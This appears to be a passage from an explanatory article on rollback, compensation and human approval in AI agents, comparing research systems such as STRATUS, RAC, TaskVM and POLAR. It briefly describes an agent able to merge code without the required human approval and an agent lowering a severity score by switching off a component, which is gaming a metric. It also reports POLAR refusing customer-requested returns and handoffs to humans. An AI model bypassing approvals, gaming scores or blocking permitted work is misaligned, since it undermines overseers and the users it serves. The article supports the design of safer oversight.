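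The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS repaired nine of 18 problems (50%), against 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight of those nine, it succeeded by restarting the failing parts, because the program that injected the faults didn't recognise the restarted parts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

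Both benchmarks are test systems without real customers. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists rollback rules like the one in STRATUS among recommended practices for agents. It adds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds, and it found only one study of agent applications in production.

### How RAC handles a failed step

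*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add compensation to existing agents. RAC sits between an agent and its tools, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. It logs each tool call as pending before the call runs, then marks it as completed or failed.

One of the paper's examples is a group of agents that edits a travel reservation. The first finds the customer's account, the second changes the flight and the hotel, and the third charges a change fee. Suppose the flight change works but the hotel change fails. RAC then takes these steps:

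1. It checks whether the error looks temporary. If so, it tries the hotel change again, with a pause before each attempt so that it doesn't overload the hotel's system.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model to find another tool that could do the same job, and tries it.
3. If that also fails, RAC uses the log to work out which completed steps depended on which others. It then compensates them, starting with the steps that nothing else depends on. Here it changes the flight back.
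4. It adds a report of the failure and the rollback to the text that the model works from. The third agent reads that the reservation hasn't changed and doesn't charge the fee.

The report matters because an agent that didn't know about the rollback might charge a fee for a change that no longer exists.

To change the flight back, RAC must identify the tool that reverses the change and the information that tool needs. Cancelling a flight, for example, requires the confirmation number from the original booking. A developer can specify which tool reverses which, or the maker of a tool can include this in its description. If neither has, RAC uses a language model to work it out.

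### Results and the comparison with SagaLLM

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a system that Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025. SagaLLM also uses compensating actions, but it plans the whole task first. According to the RAC paper, a language model drafts and refines a plan, a person approves it, and the model turns it into code that includes a compensating action for each operation. If something unexpected happens, SagaLLM plans again. RAC lets the agent decide one step at a time and responds to failures only when they occur.

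On simulated customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM had about equal success rates. RAC succeeded in 97% of airline, 100% of retail and 99% of telecom tasks, and SagaLLM in 97%, 98% and 100%. The benchmark also counts a task as a success if the agent leaves no side effects and hands the customer over to a human. In telecom, RAC finished 99% of the tasks itself, while SagaLLM finished 2% and handed over most of the rest.

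Planning in advance cost much more on five scheduling and logistics tasks. SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and RAC between 9,000 and 33,000, although almost every run of both succeeded. The team then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each of them three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times with the stronger GPT-5.4:

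| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

*Successful runs out of three, with Gemini 2.5 Flash / with GPT-5.4.*

RAC did best overall, but with the stronger model it failed the flight task (last row) in all three runs. That task tests rollback most directly, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. Perera and colleagues blame hallucinations. RAC is supposed to protect the rollback from these, but in most of the tests a language model also chose the compensating actions. The second row shows that a better model can handle some failures without RAC.

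The comparison probably favours RAC, because its developers wrote the three new tasks and had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run. They asked SagaLLM's developers for help but got no reply. They report that in one extra test without limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. In a simulation this wastes only money and time, but a real airline would receive thousands of cancellation requests.

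### Steps that have no opposite

STRATUS blocks any action that can't be undone. RAC runs such actions, and if it later finds no compensating action for one, it treats that step as having had no side effects.

Under RAC's rule, the price-plan agent could use an email tool to send 400 customers the wrong price, fail at a later step and roll back. If RAC finds no tool that offsets the emails, it treats them as harmless, skips them and continues the rollback. The model then receives a report of the rollback, though the 400 customers still have the wrong price in their inboxes. Perera and colleagues defend this choice by noting that a command that prints text has no opposite either, and that stopping for every such command would interrupt ordinary work. They leave better solutions, such as asking the user or having a model judge whether an action has side effects, to later research.

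STRATUS's rule would be just as awkward for the price-plan agent, because it would probably stop the agent from emailing anyone. The rule works better for cloud repairs, where most changes are to settings that can be restored to their old values.

RAC also rolls back everything the agent has done. Perera and colleagues argue that once a retry and an alternative have both failed, undoing only some of the steps is unlikely to help. That's reasonable for a trip, where a flight may be useless without a hotel. It makes little sense for the price plan, because customer 251's refused card is no reason to refund the other 250 customers.

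### When the rollback stops halfway

A refund can fail because the customer has closed the account, and a cancellation can fail because the airline's system is down. Early theory made little allowance for such failures. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, formally described sagas using rules that link transactions. Under one of their rules for compensation, if one transaction aborts, another must commit, but a program can't force a bank to accept a refund.

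RAC's published algorithm stops at the first compensating action that fails and sends the error to the user. Suppose the price-plan rollback works in the same way. It refunds customers in reverse order, from 250 down, and the refund for customer 100 fails. A person takes over this state:

| Customers | Number | Record | Email | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | New price | Sent | Taken |
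| 101–250 | 150 | New price | Sent | Taken and refunded |
| 251–400 | 150 | New price | Sent | None |
| 401–600 | 200 | New price | None | None |
| 601–1,000 | 400 | Old price | None | None |

The rollback has increased the number of groups from four to five. The new group, customers 101–250, is on the new plan without having paid for it. A program that checks only whether a charge exists would treat these customers as complete and never bill them. Finishing the original task now takes 1,900 further actions, up from 1,750 before the rollback, because 150 people have to pay again.

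Completing the rollback takes 1,100 actions, and only the refund to customer 100 is known to be a problem. The person should usually set that refund aside, let the program continue the rollback, and deal with the customer separately. When each step of a task depends on the one before, stopping is safer, because undoing an earlier step could break a later one that is still in place.

RAC's log should make this decision much easier than the agent's own account would. It records whether each step's call completed, failed or never got an answer, and which steps RAC has already compensated. The person also needs to know whether the agent is still running. The published algorithm sends the rollback report to the model as well, so unless the agent is paused first, it could start new work on a half-restored system while the person is still reading.

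STRATUS's guarantee doesn't hold if an undo fails, because the proof assumes that undoing always works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly undoing every change remains difficult, particularly for data inside applications and interactions with outside systems. Someone who took over after a failed undo could use the entries left on the stack as a list of changes still to reverse.

The software that supervises the agent also needs a way to call a person. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that the policy engines companies use to check requests can only allow or deny them, and can't start a rollback or pass a decision to a human.

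### Other people's changes and damage that the score misses

A saga lets others see and use each step's changes before the whole task finishes. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a database paper from 1990, explains that long tasks need this because other users can't wait for hours, and designers working together need to see each other's unfinished work. But with ordinary recovery, cancelling one user's change can force the database to cancel everything that others built on it.

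Compensation can leave other people's work in place, but that work may conflict with the restored state. Suppose one of the 200 customers who were moved to the new plan without notice sees that it allows more storage and uploads a large archive. Restoring the old plan puts her over her limit. RAC can't take her upload into account because its log contains only the agent's own tool calls.

STRATUS prevents its own agents from changing the system at the same time, but it doesn't stop an engineer working on the same outage from making changes too. If the engineer corrects a setting while STRATUS is trying a repair, undoing the repair could put the wrong value back. The undo restores only the objects that the agent touched, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Pausing the repair agent, or limiting it to a separate part of the system, would protect the engineer's work.

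STRATUS can also keep a harmful repair, because its severity score counts only alerts, broken commitments and unhealthy machines. The score misses lost data, a security hole or a wrong price unless one of these sets off an alert. For example, an agent could lower the score by switching off a noisy component that saved customers' files but that nobody had promised to keep running, and STRATUS would keep the change. STRATUS also accepts a change that leaves the score the same, so an attempt can replace one problem with another of equal weight. Before declaring a fault repaired, STRATUS separately checks that users' requests succeed, which would catch some of these mistakes. A company could add its own measures to the score, such as the number of customers whose price doesn't match their last email, but only for problems it has anticipated.

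### Retrying without paying twice

RAC first responds to a temporary error by retrying, which can repeat a step that actually worked. Suppose the agent charges customer 251 and the card processor takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The log shows a failed charge, and a retry would charge the customer twice.

An *idempotency key* prevents this. It is a unique label, such as "price-plan-customer-251", that the agent's program sends with the request. The processor stores the key with the result, and if a second request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. The program has to create the key before the first attempt, save it in the log and reuse it for every retry, because the processor treats a request with a new key as a new payment. Processors may also delete old keys after a while, so somebody who restarts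 the task weeks later should check the processor's own records first. Refunds need keys too, or restarting a half-finished rollback could refund someone twice.

A key helps only if the second request goes to the same company. If a hotel accepts a booking but its reply gets lost, RAC may book a room somewhere else. The second hotel has never seen the key, so the traveller ends up with two rooms. RAC rolls back completed steps, but its log lists the first booking as failed, so a later rollback might miss it. Asking the first hotel whether the booking exists before trying another would solve this.

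### How rare rollback is

In June 2026 Ding and colleagues found some kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 (about 6%) of the 435 works they surveyed on agents that keep information between sessions, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it took.

Ding and colleagues call their count a scoped estimate because they didn't try to cover the whole field. It covers agents with lasting memory, so it doesn't show how common rollback is in agents generally. But they ran several rounds of searches aimed at rollback, deletion and related topics, and still found few examples. A second person labelled a sample of 236 works without seeing the first person's labels, and the two agreed 82% of the time on which stages of an agent's memory each work dealt with.

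The gap matters most where mistakes are hardest to offset. For the financial, legal and security agents in the survey, Ding and colleagues found no test of whether an agent could undo a trade, court filing or grant of access after losing its authority for that action. They add that retrying or reversing a step must not repeat an irreversible effect.

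## Revisable by Design, TaskVM and POLAR: finding the irreversible steps before they run

RAC looks for a compensating action only after a step has failed, and by then the agent may have sent emails that can't be recalled. If somebody knows beforehand which steps are irreversible, the agent can stop and hand over the task before the first of them. Three research projects from 2026 work towards this. Zhai and colleagues measure how much of a task an agent could undo. TaskVM, described in *Task-State Governance*, shows users which completed steps they can still undo. POLAR searches for a way to undo an action before letting it run.

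### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the world outside the agent. The idempotent class (I) covers actions that only read, such as a database query. This is a narrower meaning of "idempotent" than the usual one. The other classes are reversible (R), compensable (K) and irreversible (X).

The *reversibility ratio* of a task *T* is the share of its available tools that fall into the first two classes:

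ρ(*T*) = (number of tools in class I or R) / (number of tools available for *T*)

The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a developer can calculate it before the agent starts. Suppose an agent has to arrange a company dinner for 20 guests, and the developer can choose between two sets of tools:

| Job | First set of tools | Class | Second set of tools | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a restaurant | Search | I | Search | I |
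| Look up the guests | Read the guest list | I | Read the guest list | I |
| Write the invitation | Save a draft | R | Save a draft | R |
| Invite the guests | Send an email | K | Send an email | K |
| Secure the table | Pay in full, without refunds | X | Place a free hold, cancellable for 48 hours | R |
| **ρ(*T*)** | **3/5 = 0.6** | | **4/5 = 0.8** | |

With the second set, choosing the wrong restaurant is easy to fix. But the agent can't finish the job, because somebody else still has to pay for the dinner, which is the irreversible step.

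The ratio is calculated from the number of tools, regardless of how often the agent uses each one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are costly or impossible to undo. For the first set, that is at least four actions in a ten-step run. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that searches eight times, emails all the guests at once and pays once takes two such actions in ten steps. If it emails the 20 guests separately, it takes 21. A developer could also raise the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 by adding five more search tools, without making any action easier to undo. The ratio is useful for comparing two ways of doing the same job, as in the table, but not for comparing different tasks.

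### What a late change of plan costs

The paper's main result follows from these definitions. Suppose the user changes the instructions partway through, and a completed step no longer fits. If the step only read something, there is nothing to undo. The agent can reverse a reversible step, usually with little extra work. It has to take a further action to compensate for a compensable step, and after an irreversible one it can't fully meet the new instructions. A better model can't avoid these consequences once the step has run. Zhai and colleagues argue that the only remedy is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

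They also derive a rule that the agent should go back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. Stopping later leaves the conflict in place, and going back further throws away good work. The proof assumes that the agent undoes everything after the chosen point. So if the dinner agent emails guests about an indoor dinner, then books a taxi for the speaker, and the user switches to a barbecue at the same address, an agent following the rule corrects the email and cancels the taxi too.

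Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. The change of plan came immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action. A separate instance of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| How the agent responded to the change | Average quality | Completed steps discarded |
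|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start (for comparison) | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Carried on with the new instructions | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 |

The rule of going back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and wasted far less work, but this depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change (2.08) and worse than starting again (2.48).

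The evidence for the ratio is weaker. Quality under the rule fell from 3.70 when ρ was 1 to 3.06 at 0.75, and was 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. Most of the drop came with the first tools whose effects the agent couldn't simply reverse. In the paper's table, the gap to the agent that knew about the change from the start was larger at 0.75 (0.77 points) than at 0.25 (0.44), although the paper's text gives the second gap as 0.87.

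Another test used a scripted program instead of a model and varied when the change arrived. When the change came before any compensable or irreversible action, the agent lost nothing under either method. When it came after all of them, the rule discarded 2.1 steps and a full restart discarded 7.67, and every method ended with about the same mediocre quality. The same should apply when a person takes over, since the person may also want something different from what the agent was doing.

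### TaskVM's preview of a rollback

TaskVM works with ordinary programs through their screens, clicking and typing as a person would. The user describes the task as the values that should change and the facts that must stay the same, and TaskVM shows both next to what the programs currently display. To postpone a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a paid-for flight must not. A separate verifier checks new screenshots before TaskVM marks the task complete, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report. However, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, does the work and verifies it, so it could make the same mistake twice. A new travel date on the screen also doesn't prove that the airline has processed a refund.

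TaskVM keeps a history of completed actions and labels each one reversible, compensable or irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, it builds a compensation plan from this history alone. For example, it unticks a ticked box and follows a mistaken announcement with a cancellation message. A preview lists which steps the rollback would restore and marks the effects it can't offset. TaskVM also locks anything that an irreversible action has changed and attaches a note explaining why.

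Each time the user pauses the task and changes it, TaskVM starts a new numbered period and discards any action the agent proposed in an earlier one. Otherwise, an agent that had decided to announce Tuesday could still send the message just after the user changed the day to Wednesday. TaskVM cannot stop actions already under way.

TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 benchmark tasks. The two ordinary agents it was compared with did so in 18 and 17, but TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as the better one. When a task called for restoring an earlier state, TaskVM did so in four of six trials. The other two agents had no command for it and failed all eight of their trials. None of the three systems passed any of the three tasks built around an irreversible action.

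The controlled user study compared TaskVM with a chat window beside a view of the agent's screen. All 37 participants used both. The agent's work was prerecorded, with the same mistakes at the same moments in each version. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat window, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM and two with the chat window.

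The study therefore measured how much control people felt they had, not whether they could recover from a real agent's mistakes. Where researchers scored the participants' own interventions, 18 of 35 were correct by the end of the trial in both versions. Participants felt more in control and trusted the system more, but didn't correct the agent more often. The extra trust could become a problem if it makes people check less.

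Fourteen participants returned to try TaskVM with a live model. Two asked for it to identify where things were likely to go wrong, or to save checkpoints there automatically. Either feature requires a way to judge a step before it runs.

### POLAR's search for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that makes this judgement by looking for the steps that would undo an action. For each tool that changes something, a person first writes down how its effect could be reversed. There are five possible relations:

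| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | Setting and clearing the same value | *w* |
| The action can be undone while a condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action offsets it at a cost | Changing a flight and paying the price difference | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | Using a single-use certificate | 0 |
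| The action has an effect outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

Here *w* is the author's confidence in the relation, from just above 0 to 1, and the loss is the share of value that the compensating action can't restore.

When the agent proposes an action, POLAR looks up the relations, checks any conditions against the current database and assembles a recovery sequence. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step. In the tests, POLAR blocked any action that scored below 0.80. In an invented example, a flight change with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and goes ahead. If the loss is 0.20, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks it. If the agent also proposes emailing a certificate in the same turn, the score is 0.

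Scoring a plan by its least reversible step prevents one irreversible action from being hidden by many reversible ones. But the score doesn't depend on how many reversals are needed, so a plan that would take 250 refunds to undo scores the same as a plan that would take one.

The recovery sequence is the most useful part for a person who has to approve the action, because they can check "change back to the 9:40 flight and pay the difference" but can't check a label such as "safe". Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis because POLAR never runs it. For example, the 9:40 flight might have sold out by the time anybody needs to change back.

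In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The four weaker of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR. In the shop, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because POLAR refused returns and exchanges that customers had asked for. Returning a purchase undoes it, so a rule against irreversible actions can stop someone else from undoing an earlier action.

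It is also unclear whether searching for a way to undo each change helped. Kang and colleagues repeated the airline test with a version that recognised only exact reversals. No airline tool had an exact reversal, so this version blocked nearly every change. It improved the score by 0.087, about as much as full POLAR did in the same series of tests (0.080). A weak agent may do better on these tasks if it changes less. The score measures completed tasks, and nobody labelled which blocked actions would have caused harm.

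POLAR's rules also classify transferring a customer to a human as an effect outside the system, so the transfer scores 0 and the version that Kang and colleagues tested would refuse it. In the price-plan example, an agent that noticed a problem with the charges couldn't hand the task back. Stopping and asking for help should always be exempt from this kind of check.

### Reversible steps first

If somebody knows the classes in advance, the agent can do the reversible work first and leave everything else until a person has approved it. For the 1,000 customers in the price plan, the work could run like this:

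1. The agent saves each new price in a separate list that the billing system doesn't read, drafts the emails and prepares the charges.
2. An ordinary program checks the list for missing addresses, expired cards and a total that looks wrong.
3. A person reviews the results and decides once whether to go ahead.
4. The agent works through the customers one at a time, changing the price, sending the email and charging the card.

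In the original version, the agent stopped after 1,250 actions, having sent 400 emails and charged 250 cards. If it stops at the same point in this version, it has produced only a list of prices and some drafts. The person can delete them, correct them or leave them for later without affecting any customer. If the agent stops during the last stage, at most one customer is partly processed.

This is why the planned handback should come before the first step that can't be reversed. Once that step has run, it's too late for the person to decide against the task. They can only finish it or compensate for what was done, often before a recovery window closes.

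The order of steps can't depend on reversibility alone. A refund offsets a charge better than a correction offsets an email, which favours charging first. But customers should hear about a new price before they pay it. Some tasks also need an irreversible step early. If a venue won't confirm a date without a non-refundable deposit, the agent has to stop for approval before paying the deposit and again before sending the invitations.

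Recovery windows also affect the order of steps. Suppose the dinner agent places its 48-hour hold on Friday at 4 p.m. and then waits for approval. If the manager doesn't read the request until Monday, they can no longer cancel the hold for free. Steps with a short recovery window should therefore come late in the preparation, even though they are technically reversible.

Software can enforce the order. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that classifies an agent's tools as reversible or irreversible and blocks the irreversible ones while the agent's plan is still tentative. For instance, an agent can't issue a refund until it has settled whether the customer is entitled to one. The system in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) holds reversible changes in a temporary store until it saves or discards them, and sends irreversible calls through a separate procedure.

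An approval step works only if the agent can't bypass it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a change to a company's code. A person reviews the change in one program, but the agent holds the login that merges it, so it can merge without approval. The remedy is for the tool itself to check for a recorded approval before it acts. In the price plan, the connection to the card processor should block charges until an approval is recorded.

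### What the waiting costs

The most obvious drawback is delay, because nobody gets the new plan until the last customer is ready and the person has looked at the result. If the agent finishes overnight, the work waits until morning.

Information also goes out of date while a task waits. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a program that treats an approval as permission for one specific execution. If the target, a value or the state of the system changes before that execution, the approval no longer counts. For example, a manager might approve cancelling the unshipped items in an order, and one of them might ship before the cancellation runs. For a batch, it is safest to list each customer separately in the approval. If 12 of 1,000 customers due to be charged cancel their accounts over the weekend, the program can set them aside and process the other 988. With a single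 approval for the whole list, it would have to ask the manager again or charge people who have left.

A single decision also concentrates the risk. If the person approves a wrong price, all 1,000 customers get it, whereas in a gradual rollout somebody might have noticed after the first 50. Releasing it to ten customers first and checking those before the rest would limit the damage but require a second decision.

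People may also approve without reading. Reviewing 1,000 emails and 1,000 charges one at a time, at five seconds each, would take nearly three hours, and few people would still be reading by the end. A single decision with a good summary is much easier to take seriously. An ordinary program, rather than the agent, should calculate the summary from the saved list, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably describe it wrongly too.

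People can misread even a good display. In TaskVM's study, participants answered questions about the state of the task and rated their confidence, which averaged about 70% with both TaskVM and the chat window. They answered every question correctly in 57% of responses with TaskVM and 45% with the chat window. The samples were small (21 and 20 responses), but the results suggest that reviewers can be fairly confident in a wrong answer.

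Kang and colleagues also built a version of POLAR that asks for consent instead of refusing. It looks for words such as "yes" or "ok" in the customer's last three messages and, if it finds one, approves the action without asking. A customer who wrote "ok, thanks" about something else could approve an irreversible change without knowing it. Consent should refer to a specific action and come after the customer has seen it.

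### When the same action has two classes

All of this assumes that somebody can classify an action before it runs. These proposals also disagree about sent emails. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* calls them irreversible, and POLAR's rules give them a score of 0. *Task-State Governance* uses a mistaken notification as an example of a compensable action, but one of its study tasks treats a sent message as irreversible.

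Deletion is harder still to classify, because whether it can be undone can depend on how it is done, as it did with Railway's dashboard and its API. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* deals with this by defining an action as reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state on its own. Deleting a file can therefore be reversible in a store that software controls but is irreversible in somebody else's. By this definition, the deletion of PocketOS's data was irreversible even though Railway later recovered it. That is the right classification for deciding whether to stop before deleting, because Crane couldn't have counted on the recovery.

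The class can also depend on the details of a request. Suppose the restaurant's small print makes any hold for more than 15 people final. A hold for ten is then reversible, but the company's hold for 20 is not. The developer who calculated a ratio of 0.8 should have got 0.6, and could not have found the mistake from the tool's name or description. The effect of `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club also depended on a detail, the state file in the folder.

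POLAR handles this best of the three because a relation can include a condition that the program checks just before the action. For example, a rule could allow a deletion only if a backup less than a day old exists. This works only if the program can detect the backup. In the tests, POLAR could read the benchmark's whole database, but a real customer sees only what the provider displays.

Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. After Railway added a delay to API deletions, a rule that still called them irreversible would have been too strict. If a provider shortened or removed such a delay, an old rule would approve deletions that had become final. Kang and colleagues warn of a similar error. If the rules' author forgets to record that a tool has an irreversible effect, POLAR approves the tool because it finds a way to reverse the other effects.

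It is safer to record a class for each route and kind of request than for a word like "delete", and to treat unknown actions as irreversible. This default will sometimes hold up harmless work, as POLAR's refusals did in the shop. For the most important actions, a developer can run the action and its supposed reversal on a test copy and compare the result with the original. If the test uses the same route as the agent, this is stronger evidence than a rule written from the documentation.
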